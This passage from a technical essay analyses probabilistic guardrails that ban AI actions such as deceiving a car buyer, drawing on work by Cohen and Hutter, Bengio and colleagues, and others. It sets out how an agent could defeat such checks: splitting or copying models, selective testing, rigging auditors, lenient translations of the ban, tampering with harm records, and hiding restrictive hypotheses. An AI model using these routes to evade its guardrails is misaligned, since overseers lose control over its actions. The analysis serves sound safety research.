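Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories, each consisting of past actions, observations and rewards plus the action the agent is about to take. Such an event needs no translation between ontologies, just like a ban written in terms of inputs. Much of the car sale fits this definition, although Cohen and Hutter do not discuss deception.

The agent's history includes the repair file it has read, the buyer's question and the reply it is about to send. A program could check this history for an event in which the agent has read about a collision, the buyer has asked about the car's past, and the reply leaves out the collision. This event would cover the true but selective answers that pass Model B's test for false statements, and its definition doesn't refer to the buyer's beliefs.

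But whether the agent deceives the buyer also depends on what the buyer already knows. One buyer may have heard about the collision from his mechanic while another has not, and the agent's history can be identical in both cases, so no set of histories separates them. Designers could instead use the set of histories in which deception is probable, but the translation problem would return because different models of the buyer would give different probabilities and therefore different sets.

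The theorem partly gets around this. It covers every event in its complexity class, including the set of histories in which deception is probable according to the true model under the intended reading. Nobody needs to know which set that is. However, a program must be able to decide membership in it quickly, and working out someone's beliefs from a long conversation can take a lot of computation. The set's definition may also be long, in which case the twin probably has a very low prior.

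A more practical difficulty is that deception has many precedents. Suppose the mentor is a human seller who once misleads a customer and still earns a reward. The twin gave that reward a probability of zero, so the twin's weight drops to zero and the theorem's guarantee no longer covers deception in general. It may still cover narrower events, such as misleading a buyer about a collision.

Another result from Cohen and Hutter does not require defining deception. As β approaches 1, the probability approaches 1 that the agent never takes an action that the mentor would have no chance of taking, provided that a program can identify those actions quickly enough. The guarantee therefore covers deception if the mentor never deceives. This is a lot to ask of a human mentor, whose probability of deceiving must be exactly zero in every situation the agent may reach.

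### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues address guardrails more directly. Each of their models gives a probability for the harm variable H. Nobody can identify the true model, so they look for an upper bound on the probability it gives.

Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. It also assumes that the true model has a positive prior and that no two models give the same probabilities to the observations. The posterior of the true model τ\* then approaches 1. The guardrail picks the cautious model τ̃ with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Write P for a model's posterior and h for its harm probability. Once the true model has the highest posterior,

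$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The first step holds because no model has a higher probability than τ\*, and the second because τ̃ has the highest product of model probability and harm probability. Dividing by P(τ\*) shows that the cautious model's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. In the car sale, the products are 0.27 for Model A, 0.011 for B and 0.0075 for C, so the guardrail uses Model A's harm probability of 0.9.

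The theorem guarantees that this limit holds from some point on, but not a way to tell when that point has come. How soon it comes depends on how much the models' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true model's weight to a rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Suppose one model correctly predicts that half of all buyers will buy, while a rival predicts 60%. Each buyer then adds about 0.02 on average, so it takes about 340 buyers to raise the ratio a thousandfold.

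An agent's observations are rarely independent, because it chooses its actions based on what it has already seen. Bengio and colleagues' second result drops the independence assumption. Like the precedent theorem, it starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of that posterior to a stock price that doesn't rise on average. If the price could grow by a factor of 1/δ with a probability above δ, a trader could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting.

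This fact immediately gives a weak limit, equal to the highest product of weight and harm probability, divided by the product of δ and the true model's prior. If that prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the limit for the car sale is 0.27/0.005 = 54, which is useless because probabilities never exceed 1.

A better limit comes from the α-rule. It ranks the models by weight and keeps model i if

$$P(i)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{j\text{ ranked at or above }i}P(j)$$

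Model B always passes, Model A passes if α is at most 0.30/0.85 = 0.353, and Model C passes if α is at most 0.15. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is in the plausible set at every step. When it is, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability for every action the agent considers.

| Rule | Models consulted | Probability used | Verdict at 0.3 |
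|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A, B, C | 0.2885 | allow |
| Highest product | A | 0.9 | block |
| β = 0.5 | B | 0.02 | allow |
| β = 0.8 | B, A | 0.9 | block |
| α = 0.4 | B | 0.02 | allow |
| α = 0.3 | B, A | 0.9 | block |
| α = 0.1 | B, A, C | 0.9 | block |

(Cohen and Hutter apply the β-rule to rewards. The table applies it to the ban.)

If α = 1 − β, the α-rule selects only models that the β-rule also selects, and it may select far fewer. Suppose one model has weight 0.5 and 500 others have weight 0.001 each. With β = 0.9985, the β-rule selects 499 of the light models, whereas the α-rule with α = 0.0015 selects 166.

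To set α, designers need the prior of the true model. They don't know which model is true, so they have to guess a lower limit for that prior. If they guess 0.1 and accept a 5% risk of failure, α must be below 0.005. If the top model has a weight of 0.55, the set can then contain at most 120 models. If they instead guess one in 100,000, the set can contain about 1.2 million.

Better mathematics would not remove this drawback in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two models in which the first observation is a 1. The true model assigned this probability δ, and the rival assigned it probability 1. If the true model's prior is small, its weight drops almost to δ times that prior. It never recovers, because the two models make the same predictions from then on.

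Both theorems also require the true model to be among the candidates. In another of Bengio and colleagues' examples, the data come from a fair coin, but the agent considers only two biased coins, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails by the same amount. The ratio of the weights it gives them swings back and forth forever, reaching new extremes, so the agent would sometimes be almost certain of one wrong model and sometimes of the other.

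### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

The theorem for independent data requires every two models to differ in the observations they predict. It therefore doesn't cover a hard case for a ban, where two models predict the same observations for everything the agent will ever see and differ only in what counts as a violation. Designers could merge the two into one model, but it would have a single harm probability, so in merging them the designers would already have decided what the ban means.

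The guarantee can fail permanently if models that predict the same data are kept separate. Suppose the intended reading of "deceive" has a weight of 0.1 and gives a message a 0.4 probability of violating the ban, while a narrower reading has a weight of 0.9 and gives it a probability of 0.05. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.04 for the intended reading and 0.045 for the narrower one, so the guardrail picks the narrower reading and allows the message. More data won't change the weights, because both readings predict the same data.

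The theorem for dependent data permits duplicates of this kind. With α below 0.1, the guardrail checks the message against both readings and blocks it at 0.4. The worst-case rule can therefore protect against an ambiguity that evidence will never resolve. But this protection depends on the prior the designers choose. If they give the intended reading a weight of 0.001 and set α at 0.005, the guardrail will never check messages against that reading.

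Bengio and colleagues apply this to their two models, one of harm that has occurred and one of harm that someone has recorded. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both models until the recording first fails. If the model of harm that has occurred also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

After the recording fails, the evidence favours the wrong reading. Suppose the two models start with equal weights, and the agent then causes harm that the records don't show. If such a record had probability 0.01 under the first model and 0.99 under the second, the first model's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A second unrecorded harm reduces it to about 0.0001, and with α = 0.005 the model drops out of the plausible set. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee covers whichever model generates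 the data, which is the model of recorded harm once the recording has failed.

Concealed deception works the same way. If the records consist of buyers' complaints, they fail the first time the agent fools a buyer completely, since that buyer won't complain. The guardrail has to stop that first success, because afterwards the lack of a complaint will make the intended reading look mistaken.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar pair of models for rewards. In one, the reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that consults both models would assign the seizure no more value than it has under the satisfaction model, which is presumably not much. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument and say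 that such reassurances need more rigour.

### The price in harmless actions

These bounds limit how far the guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it. Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem and note that some simple models may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. For example, a model might predict that any message containing a word the agent has never used will deceive the buyer. This model fits every past conversation, and if the guardrail uses it, the agent never uses a new word, so the prediction is never tested. Lowering α strengthens the guarantee but also admits more models like this one.

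The theorems suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and Cohen and Hutter's results show how this helps with rewards. When the mentor uses a new word and a good reward follows, the agent gives less weight to the models that predicted disaster. Over time, every model in the plausible set comes to agree with the true model about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour.

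The mechanism may not work for a ban, because the agent may never observe whether a violation occurred. A model in which the mentor's new word secretly misled the buyer can predict the same data as a model in which it did not. The demonstration rules out the first model only if the designers tell the system that whatever the mentor does is harmless. That makes the mentor's conduct part of the definition of deception, so any misleading habits the mentor has would count as harmless.

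### Caution from an average

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar caution with an agent that averages over a very broad class of computable environments instead of taking a minimum over models. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain from trying anything new and could lose a lot.

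If q is the probability that the agent gets −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over when this value drops to −1 or below. With L = 1,999, q = 0.001 is enough to trigger this. An averaging guardrail can use the same idea by lowering its threshold. A model with weight w and harm probability p contributes wp to the average, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.0015 blocks any action to which a model with weight above 0.005 assigns a harm probability above 0.3. The difference between the two rules therefore depends partly on how low the designers set the threshold for the average.

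Ebtekar and Cohen prove a version of the precedent theorem that holds with certainty. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event E, and let C be a constant. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does. A larger L also gives some protection after a mentor has broken the precedent. The agent's policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

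$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)\;>\;L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If the right-hand side is 1,000, the first 36 occurrences can come only from mentors. This suits deception better than an all-or-nothing rule about precedents, because one white lie from a mentor would not end the protection. But each extra bit in the definition doubles the required L. A 1,000-bit program, the length of just 125 characters of ordinary text, would require an L of more than 10^301.

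Ebtekar and Cohen can also limit the agent's overcaution. The expected number of steps on which a mentor takes over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward and w_μ is the prior of the true environment. The number is finite however long the agent runs, but it can be very large. If L is a million, γ is 0.9 and w_μ is 2^−100, it is about 700 million steps. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random to learn from it, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step. In the long run it does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps.

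The agent still avoids novelty, whether good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that it also can't achieve any result that requires more skill than any mentor has and that a simple program can recognise. The agent is also uncomputable. It might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor that then took control of the original might be too late to stop the successor.

### Bans in ordinary language

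Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to turn a rule in ordinary language into a variable that has a probability. Labelling enough examples by hand would be impractical, so they propose a system that learns to interpret sentences as formal variables and assigns probabilities to several interpretations.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that an output violates at least one of them. This can be stricter than using the highest probability for any single interpretation. Suppose an output has a 0.2 probability of violating one interpretation and an independent 0.2 probability of violating another. The highest single probability is 0.2, but the probability of violating at least one is 0.36, which is above the threshold of 0.3. With enough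 such interpretations, an output with only a small risk under each would exceed the threshold.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. The team works at LawZero, the AI safety organisation Yoshua Bengio founded, and at other institutions. Designers state H in ordinary language, and a predictor estimates its probability. The guardrail blocks an output if it would raise the odds of H by more than a set factor compared with giving no output. Because the predictor approximates the full posterior, this guardrail averages over models and interpretations instead of using the worst case.

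The design depends on a property that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call semantic coverage. A predictor has this property if it never confidently excludes the intended reading of a sentence unless the data logically rule that reading out. They assume that a predictor with enough data and computation will have it, and they propose to test it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

But coverage may not be enough under an averaging rule. Suppose the intended reading has a weight of 0.1, a message certainly violates it, and no other reading forbids the message. The predicted probability of a violation is then 0.1. If that probability is 0.05 with no output, the message roughly doubles the odds, and a guardrail that permits a threefold rise would allow it. The α-rule with α at 0.1 or below would block the message.

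The LawZero design has a new answer to the harm-recording problem. It treats most sources as communication acts, so a safety log enters the data as "the log states that no harm occurred", and the predictor has to infer whether the separate statement "no harm occurred" is true. If a harm goes unrecorded, the predictor can explain the empty log by a faulty recorder rather than by redefining harm. Whether it does so depends on how firmly other evidence, such as hospital visits or repair bills, fixes the meaning of "harm". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect it to, because a single fact can explain many reports at once, but they treat this as an assumption to test. When a deception leaves no trace except the agent's own account, the predictor has little other evidence to use.

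Unlike the earlier bounds, their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. It measures safety against the posterior, not the true model, and doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data. The designers still have to choose H. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it plays no part in training the predictor. But they add that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. An agent that proposes actions to the guardrail could apply that kind of optimisation.

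## Does the worst-case rule remove the incentive to favour permissive models?

A world model is permissive if the translated ban forbids little of what the agent wants to do, and restrictive if it forbids much. For the sales agent, Model B is permissive and Model A is restrictive. When the guardrail averages over models, even a small shift of weight from A to B helps the agent.

Suppose the guardrail follows the worst-case rule and picks its plausible set by the α-rule, with α = 0.2. It uses Models B and A and blocks the message because A gives 0.9. Moving 0.1 of weight from A to B changes nothing, since A is still in the set and still gives 0.9. But if the agent moves slightly more than 0.13, only Model B remains in the set, and the worst case falls from 0.9 to 0.02. The worst-case rule therefore removes the incentive to make small shifts, but leaves a strong incentive to make one large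 enough to exclude A.

(The weights in these examples are invented, and the proofs and calculations about them are original unless the text names a source.)

### What a maximum guarantees

Let h(τ) be the probability of a violation under model τ. If every model in a set S also belongs to a larger set T, then

$$\max_{\tau\in S} h(\tau)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in T} h(\tau)$$

because the model with the highest value in S is also in T. Adding a permissive model to the plausible set therefore can't lower the worst case, and neither can adding a thousand of them. Changing the weights of models within the set has no effect either.

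This is an advantage over averaging, but it holds only if no model leaves the set and each model keeps the same translation of the ban, so that h stays the same.

The result also applies only to the plausible set, not to the longer list of candidates the guardrail picks that set from. Adding a candidate to the list can lower the worst case by pushing an old one out of the set. Suppose someone adds a Model D, under which nothing counts as deception, and it takes half of the total weight. The other models' weights halve, leaving A with 0.15. That is only 0.16 of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it, so the α-rule drops A and the guardrail allows the message.

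### Splitting a restrictive model

Suppose someone replaces Model A with four variants that differ only in how long buyers remember a conversation. Each variant still gives the message a 0.9 probability of deception, and each gets a quarter of A's weight, or 0.075. The verdict can change even though nobody has learned anything new about buyers or cars.

| Candidates | Rule | Models consulted | Worst case | Verdict at 0.3 |
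|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | α = 0.2 | B, A | 0.9 | block |
| Four variants of A, B, C | α = 0.2 | B, C | 0.05 | allow |
| A, B, C | β = 0.8 | B, A | 0.9 | block |
| Four variants of A, B, C | β = 0.8 | B, C, two variants of A | 0.9 | block |

Under the α-rule, all four variants of A drop out, because the highest-ranked one has 0.075 out of 0.775, less than a tenth. Model C moves up to second place and joins the set with 0.15 out of 0.70. Under the β-rule, B and C together reach 0.70, so the set must also include two variants of A to exceed 0.8.

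The β-rule always uses at least one model from any group with a total weight of at least 1 − β, however finely the group is split. As Cohen and Hutter define the rule, the models it uses have a total weight strictly greater than β. If none of them belonged to the group, the two totals would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

The member that stays might be the mildest. For a guarantee about verdicts, the group should consist of all the models that put the violation above the threshold. If these models together hold at least 1 − β of the posterior, the β-rule blocks the action.

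Splitting a model doesn't contradict the α-rule's safety theorem. Bengio and colleagues limit α to the accepted risk δ times the true model's prior, so the limit shrinks with the prior. If the true model is one of four equal variants, its prior is four times smaller, and α has to be four times smaller as well. The guarantee no longer holds if somebody splits the model after the designers have set α.

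An α of 0.2 keeps the arithmetic easy to follow but is far too large for the theorem. Even if A's prior were 0.30, δ would have to be more than two-thirds. With α = 0.005, it takes 86 equal variants of A to exclude them all. Writing that many by hand would be tedious, but a program could generate them easily.

Designers could also stop ranking models and add up the posterior weight of every model that puts the probability of a violation above the threshold. The guardrail would block the action if the total reached a fixed share κ. The true model's posterior will probably never fall below δ times its prior, so if κ is no higher than that, this rule is as likely as the α-rule to block every action that the true model puts above the threshold. Replacing the true model with identical copies doesn't change how its total weight behaves, so κ can stay the same.

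Philosophers have met a similar problem in ethics. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses the rule that someone unsure about morality should follow the moral theory they find most credible. In William MacAskill's counterexample, a person is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but is unsure how much extra. She spreads her confidence over many versions and finds each less credible than utilitarianism, so under the rule she should follow utilitarianism.

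One reply that Gustafsson defends is to count two theories as one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. A guardrail could merge models in the same way. But an agent that wanted to stop the variants of A from being merged could make them disagree about one obscure case, such as a motorbike auction. The κ rule avoids this problem because it groups models by their verdict on the action at hand.

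Gustafsson objects to a similar grouping in ethics because always doing what is most likely to be right can lead a person to cycle between options. A guardrail that only vetoes single actions doesn't rank options, so it can't cycle in this way, but it can still be inconsistent. With κ = 0.2, it would allow two messages if one group of models with a total weight of 0.15 predicts that the first will deceive someone and a separate group with the same weight predicts this of the second, even though models with a total weight of 0.30 predict that sending both will deceive someone.

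### Copies and neighbourhoods

Near-copies can distort the weights even if nobody is trying to manipulate them. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, shows this with a problem from ordinary statistics. Suppose a researcher wants to predict an outcome from ten measurements, nine of which are nearly identical proxies for each other. There are 1,024 ways to choose which measurements to use, so a uniform prior gives each model a probability of 1/1,024, including the one that uses only the tenth, distinctive measurement. Each further proxy would halve that probability. George argues that there are effectively four kinds of model, which use only the distinctive measurement, only the proxies, both or neither, and that each kind should get 1/4.

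The same distortion could remove Model A even if nobody splits it. If every copy of Model B keeps B's full odds against A, three extra copies bring B's total share to 0.83, so the β-rule with β = 0.8 stops before it reaches A.

George's remedy, which he calls a dilution prior, makes the copies share the weight of their neighbourhood of similar models. Adding three copies of B would then not increase the group's total weight. But the four variants of A also shared their weight, and the α-rule dropped them because each had so little. A dilution prior therefore needs a rule based on the weight of whole groups, such as the β-rule or the κ rule.

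Correcting for near-identical models also requires a measure of how similar two models are. George reports a suggestion from J. M. Steele to weight each model by the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models then get 1/3 each, and if two of them become almost identical, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. The correction is incomplete when there are more than two groups of similar models. If someone adds three copies of one of three equally distant models, the combined weight of that model and its copies rises from 1/3 to 4/9, so an agent could still gain a little by copying a permissive model.

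One of George's distances compares models by what they predict about the data, which creates a further problem for a ban. As long as the recording works, the model of harm that has occurred and the model of recorded harm are at distance zero by this measure. They would have to share one neighbourhood's weight, even though the ban depends on the difference between them.

The agent could not split A or copy B if only a separate evaluator had access to the models and their weights, and the agent could only send it proposed actions. A prior that fixes the total weight of each neighbourhood of similar models in advance would also handle copies that arise by accident, but only if people can tell which models are similar when the models share few concepts.

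### Choosing which evidence to collect

Even if the list of models is fixed and the evaluator applies Bayes' rule perfectly, the agent may be able to choose what the evaluator learns. Suppose there are two models, a permissive one with weight 0.70 and a restrictive one with weight 0.30. With α = 0.2, the guardrail consults both and blocks the message.

The agent proposes a test on some buyers. With probability 0.75 the result is reassuring and lowers the restrictive model's weight to 0.10. Otherwise the result is alarming and raises the weight to 0.90. The test is unbiased, since the expected weight is still 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. However, a weight of 0.10 is too low for the restrictive model to stay in the plausible set, so there is a 75% chance that the guardrail allows the message after the test. An alarming result leaves the agent no worse off, because the guardrail was already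 blocking the message.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of influence using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't hide or falsify results, but he chooses what to investigate. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

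This works because Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the judge's possible later beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain in this way whenever the receiver's default action isn't the one the sender wants and small changes in belief wouldn't alter it. A guardrail that blocks a message by a comfortable margin meets both conditions. An averaging guardrail has the same weakness because it also compares a number with a threshold.

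The sales agent can unlock the message more than three times in four. Its best test is always reassuring if the permissive model is true. If the restrictive model is true, the test is reassuring just often enough that a reassuring result leaves that model's weight slightly below α. The probability of unlocking the message then approaches (1 − r)/(1 − α), where r is the restrictive model's weight before the test.

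| α | Chance of unlocking the message | Chance if the restrictive model is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.583 |
| 0.05 | 0.737 | 0.123 |
| 0.005 | 0.704 | 0.012 |

With a small α, the agent gains almost nothing beyond the 0.70 probability that the permissive model is correct. Bengio and colleagues' limit on how far the true model's posterior can fall implies the same for any series of tests. If the restrictive model is true and has a prior of 0.30, the probability that its posterior ever drops to 0.005 is at most 0.005/0.30, or about 1.7%, whatever the agent chooses to test. A low α is therefore a good defence against selective testing, though it brings more overcautious models into the set.

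This defence works only if the evaluator sees every result. Suppose the restrictive model is true and the agent's original test gives a reassuring result one time in four. If the agent can run the test on five different buyers and report only a reassuring result, it will have one to report 76% of the time.

A separate evaluator isn't enough if the agent still chooses the tests. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a pharmaceutical company that decides which initial animal tests to perform. The evaluator would have to choose the tests itself, and in the car sale it might also have to run them by talking to buyers. Fixing the prior doesn't help, because the agent exploits correct updates from that prior.

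Keeping the weights secret might help somewhat. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) works out optimal signals for a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, in the case with two possible states. In the car sale, an agent that didn't know r couldn't tell how misleading its test could be and still unlock the message. It could still use a test that always identifies the true model, which unlocks the message only when the permissive model is true. But the agent might learn the weights by watching which messages the guardrail blocks.

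### Judging the plan before the test

The guardrail in this example is inconsistent over time. Before the test, it blocks the message because of the restrictive model. After a reassuring result, it drops that model completely, even though such a result was foreseeable. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, finds a similar conflict in an economic theory of cautious learners who discard theories that have become implausible. He shows that this leads to choices that sharply contradict the learners' aversion to ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves).

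One remedy is to apply the worst-case rule to the whole plan of running the test and then sending the message if the result is reassuring. Under the restrictive model, the agent's best test with α = 0.2 is reassuring 58% of the time, and the message then deceives the buyer with probability 0.9. The plan therefore has a 0.525 probability of deception, so the guardrail blocks it. The plan passes only if the test is reassuring at most a third of the time under the restrictive model. This limit lowers the agent's best chance of unlocking the message from 0.875 to 0.8.

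The check on plans has to be used together with the check on each message. On its own, the check on plans would let the agent roll a die and send the misleading message on a 1 or a 2, because a third of 0.9 is only 0.3. It also requires the evaluator to predict what the agent will do later.

Committing to a plan also stops the agent from gaining through a test whose reliability the evaluator doesn't know. The agent might offer such a test in the hope that a cautious evaluator would respond badly to the extra uncertainty. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) shows that when both sides judge by the worst case and the receiver (here, the evaluator) sticks to a plan made in advance, the sender (the agent) can do no better with such a test than with one of known reliability. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) finds that a sender can gain from such tests when a very cautious receiver decides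 afresh after each message, though this depends on which action the receiver regards as safe.

Freezing the plausible set would make the choice of evidence irrelevant, because no result could remove a model. But Model A would block the message forever, even if the records of ten thousand buyers refuted it.

### Rigging the answer

In all these tests, the truth about buyers is fixed and the agent chooses only how to reveal it. In other cases, the agent's choices determine the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while they are still learning what it is. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and who adopts the first career that either parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is easier and earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for succeeding as a doctor.

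Suppose the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour. Then the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process *uninfluenceable*. If the child instead knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is *riggable*. The incentive to rig is so strong that the agent will accept a loss under every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because it then gets 9 instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father.

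In a middle case, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, so the child can't make "banker" more likely by asking one parent instead of the other. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *unriggable* if no policy changes the expected goal in this way. But the child can still influence the answer, because the choice of parent decides it whenever the parents disagree.

In their chess example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent is supposed to want that colour to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal it will receive, so that it wants its own colour to lose. Its chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

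For a ban, two auditors who interpret "deceive" differently might play the role of the parents. If the first auditor to review a message decides which interpretation applies, an agent that knows them will go to the lenient one. The worst-case rule doesn't help, because every model in the set then uses the lenient interpretation. Making the process uninfluenceable would stop the agent from choosing the interpretation this way, but not from selecting evidence. The test on buyers was already uninfluenceable, and the agent still gained from it because the guardrail acts on a threshold.

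Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process. Suppose an agent is told to pursue whatever goal is written in a certain envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. Designers could similarly define "deceive" as a particular auditor would have interpreted it if the agent had never approached anyone.

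The drawback is that people have to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers couldn't freely correct the reading later. Someone also has to define what counts as an auditor and a review, and the evaluator must estimate an answer that nobody ever gave.

### Choosing the translation

Instead of removing Model A, an agent that controls the translation can keep it in the set and translate "deceive" there as "make a false statement". Since all the seller's statements are true, A might give the message a probability of 0.02. The worst case across all three models would then be only Model C's 0.05.

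The natural repair is to take the worst case over translations too. Let Φ be the list of acceptable translations for each model. The guardrail then uses

$$\max_{\tau\in S}\;\max_{\varphi\in\Phi_\tau}\;P(H=1\mid a,\tau,\varphi)$$

Adding a permissive model or a permissive translation can't lower the worst-case probability of a violation. If the set of models contains the true model, and that model's list of translations contains the intended one, the worst-case probability is at least the true probability.

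This repair also makes Model B less attractive to the agent. Suppose B's list includes both the test for false statements and the behavioural test for false belief, which gives the message a probability of 0.85. B's worst case then rises from 0.02 to 0.85, which is enough to block the message without A. The agent then gains nothing by pushing A out of the set.

If the designers treat each pair of a model and a translation as a separate hypothesis, adding translations reduces the weight of each pair. Suppose Model A has four equally weighted translations and only the intended one rules out the message. The intended pair has a weight of 0.075, so the α-rule with α = 0.2 ignores it. The β-rule with β = 0.8 may ignore it too, because 0.075 is less than 1 − β = 0.2. An agent could therefore split A's weight just by suggesting new readings of the ban. To prevent this, the guardrail should first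 choose models by their total weight, then take the maximum over each chosen model's translations.

Under the worst-case rule, one contrived translation can block everything. For the model that merges deceived and informed owners into a single state, a list of every possible map would include one that sends "owner" to "deceived owner" with certainty, so the guardrail would block even a completely honest sale. Limiting the list to maps that score nearly as well as the best one helps only a little. If designers admit maps whose score is within 1 of the minimum, the worst case is still 0.77.

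A separate evaluator can keep the agent from choosing translations, but somebody still has to decide which ones belong on the list. Freezing the list prevents lenient additions, but it also leaves the list with no translations for models introduced later.

### Models with no counterpart for the concept

Suppose nobody has found an acceptable translation of "deceive" for Model B. The guardrail still has to do something when B is in the plausible set.

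The guardrail could score the missing concept as safe, so that Model B gives every action a probability of 0. This does no harm while Model A is in the set, because the maximum is still 0.9. But if only Model B is left, the guardrail will allow everything. The agent then has a strong reason to favour models that can't express the ban, which is the original incentive in its most extreme form.

Scoring the concept as a violation reverses the incentive. Model B would assign every action a violation probability of 1, so the guardrail would block both a lie about the collision and a full disclosure of it. Since B has more weight than any other model, no sensible α or β would exclude it. The agent would then have an incentive to discredit B, even if B predicts buyers better than the other models do.

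Under the worst-case rule, a score blocks everything if it is above the threshold of 0.3 and otherwise blocks nothing, so a score between 0 and 1 doesn't offer a compromise. A score of 0.2, which would be mildly cautious under an average, never blocks anything.

Treating unknown cases as safe also gives the agent a reason not to find out whether they are. Armstrong and colleagues observed this in a simulation where an agent on a small grid could collect money, as a banker would, or a stethoscope, as a doctor would. Both parents were certain to say "doctor", but until the agent asked one of them, its goal counted as half banker and half doctor. It learned to collect the money without asking. This scored 4.9 under the agent's own goal but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it, where fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. A sales agent whose untranslated models count as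 safe would likewise have no reason to request a translation.

It may be better to pass the case to a person when models without the concept hold more than a certain share of the weight. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would refer every message in the car sale until someone had translated the ban for Model B. This is slow, and the person may have no better idea of how to apply the concept, but it gives both the agent and its designers a reason to get the ban translated. A separate evaluator should then choose the translator, because otherwise the agent will look for a lenient one. Restricting the set to models that already have the concept would avoid the problem, but it might exclude the true model and so lose the guarantees that depend on it.

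### Who proposes the hypotheses

An agent that supplies the candidate models can leave out Model A. The maximum is then over B and C, and no choice of α or β will add A. Cohen and Hutter avoid this in theory by fixing the class of models from the start. The class can include every computable environment, but they can't ensure that anyone could compute the weights in a class that large.

A practical system has to search for plausible models, and the search can miss restrictive ones. Suppose the evaluator samples models in proportion to their weight. Ten draws will miss Model A, which has a weight of 0.30, less than 3% of the time. But a hundred draws will miss a model with a weight of 0.005 about 61% of the time, and the evaluator needs about 600 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. George points out that common sampling methods also drift towards large clusters of similar models, so many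 near-copies of a permissive model can keep the search away from an isolated restrictive one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to find cautious but plausible models quickly. They warn that approximating the α-rule's set is much harder than approximating the posterior. Whoever trains the network has some control over the verdicts, because if the network fails to find restrictive models, the effect is the same as if an agent had hidden them.

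Freezing the list of candidates would stop the agent from adding or removing any, but the list might lack the true model. A compromise is to reserve a fixed share of the prior, say 0.1, for new models. Until new evidence arrives, even a million permissive new models could lower Model A's weight only from 0.30 to 0.27. This is still above 0.2, so the β-rule with β = 0.8 would still block the message. But if the true model is added later, it also starts with very little weight. If 1,000 new models share the reserve equally, each has a prior of 0.0001. For a 5% risk of failure, α would have to be below 0.000005, and the set could then include a huge number of overcautious models.

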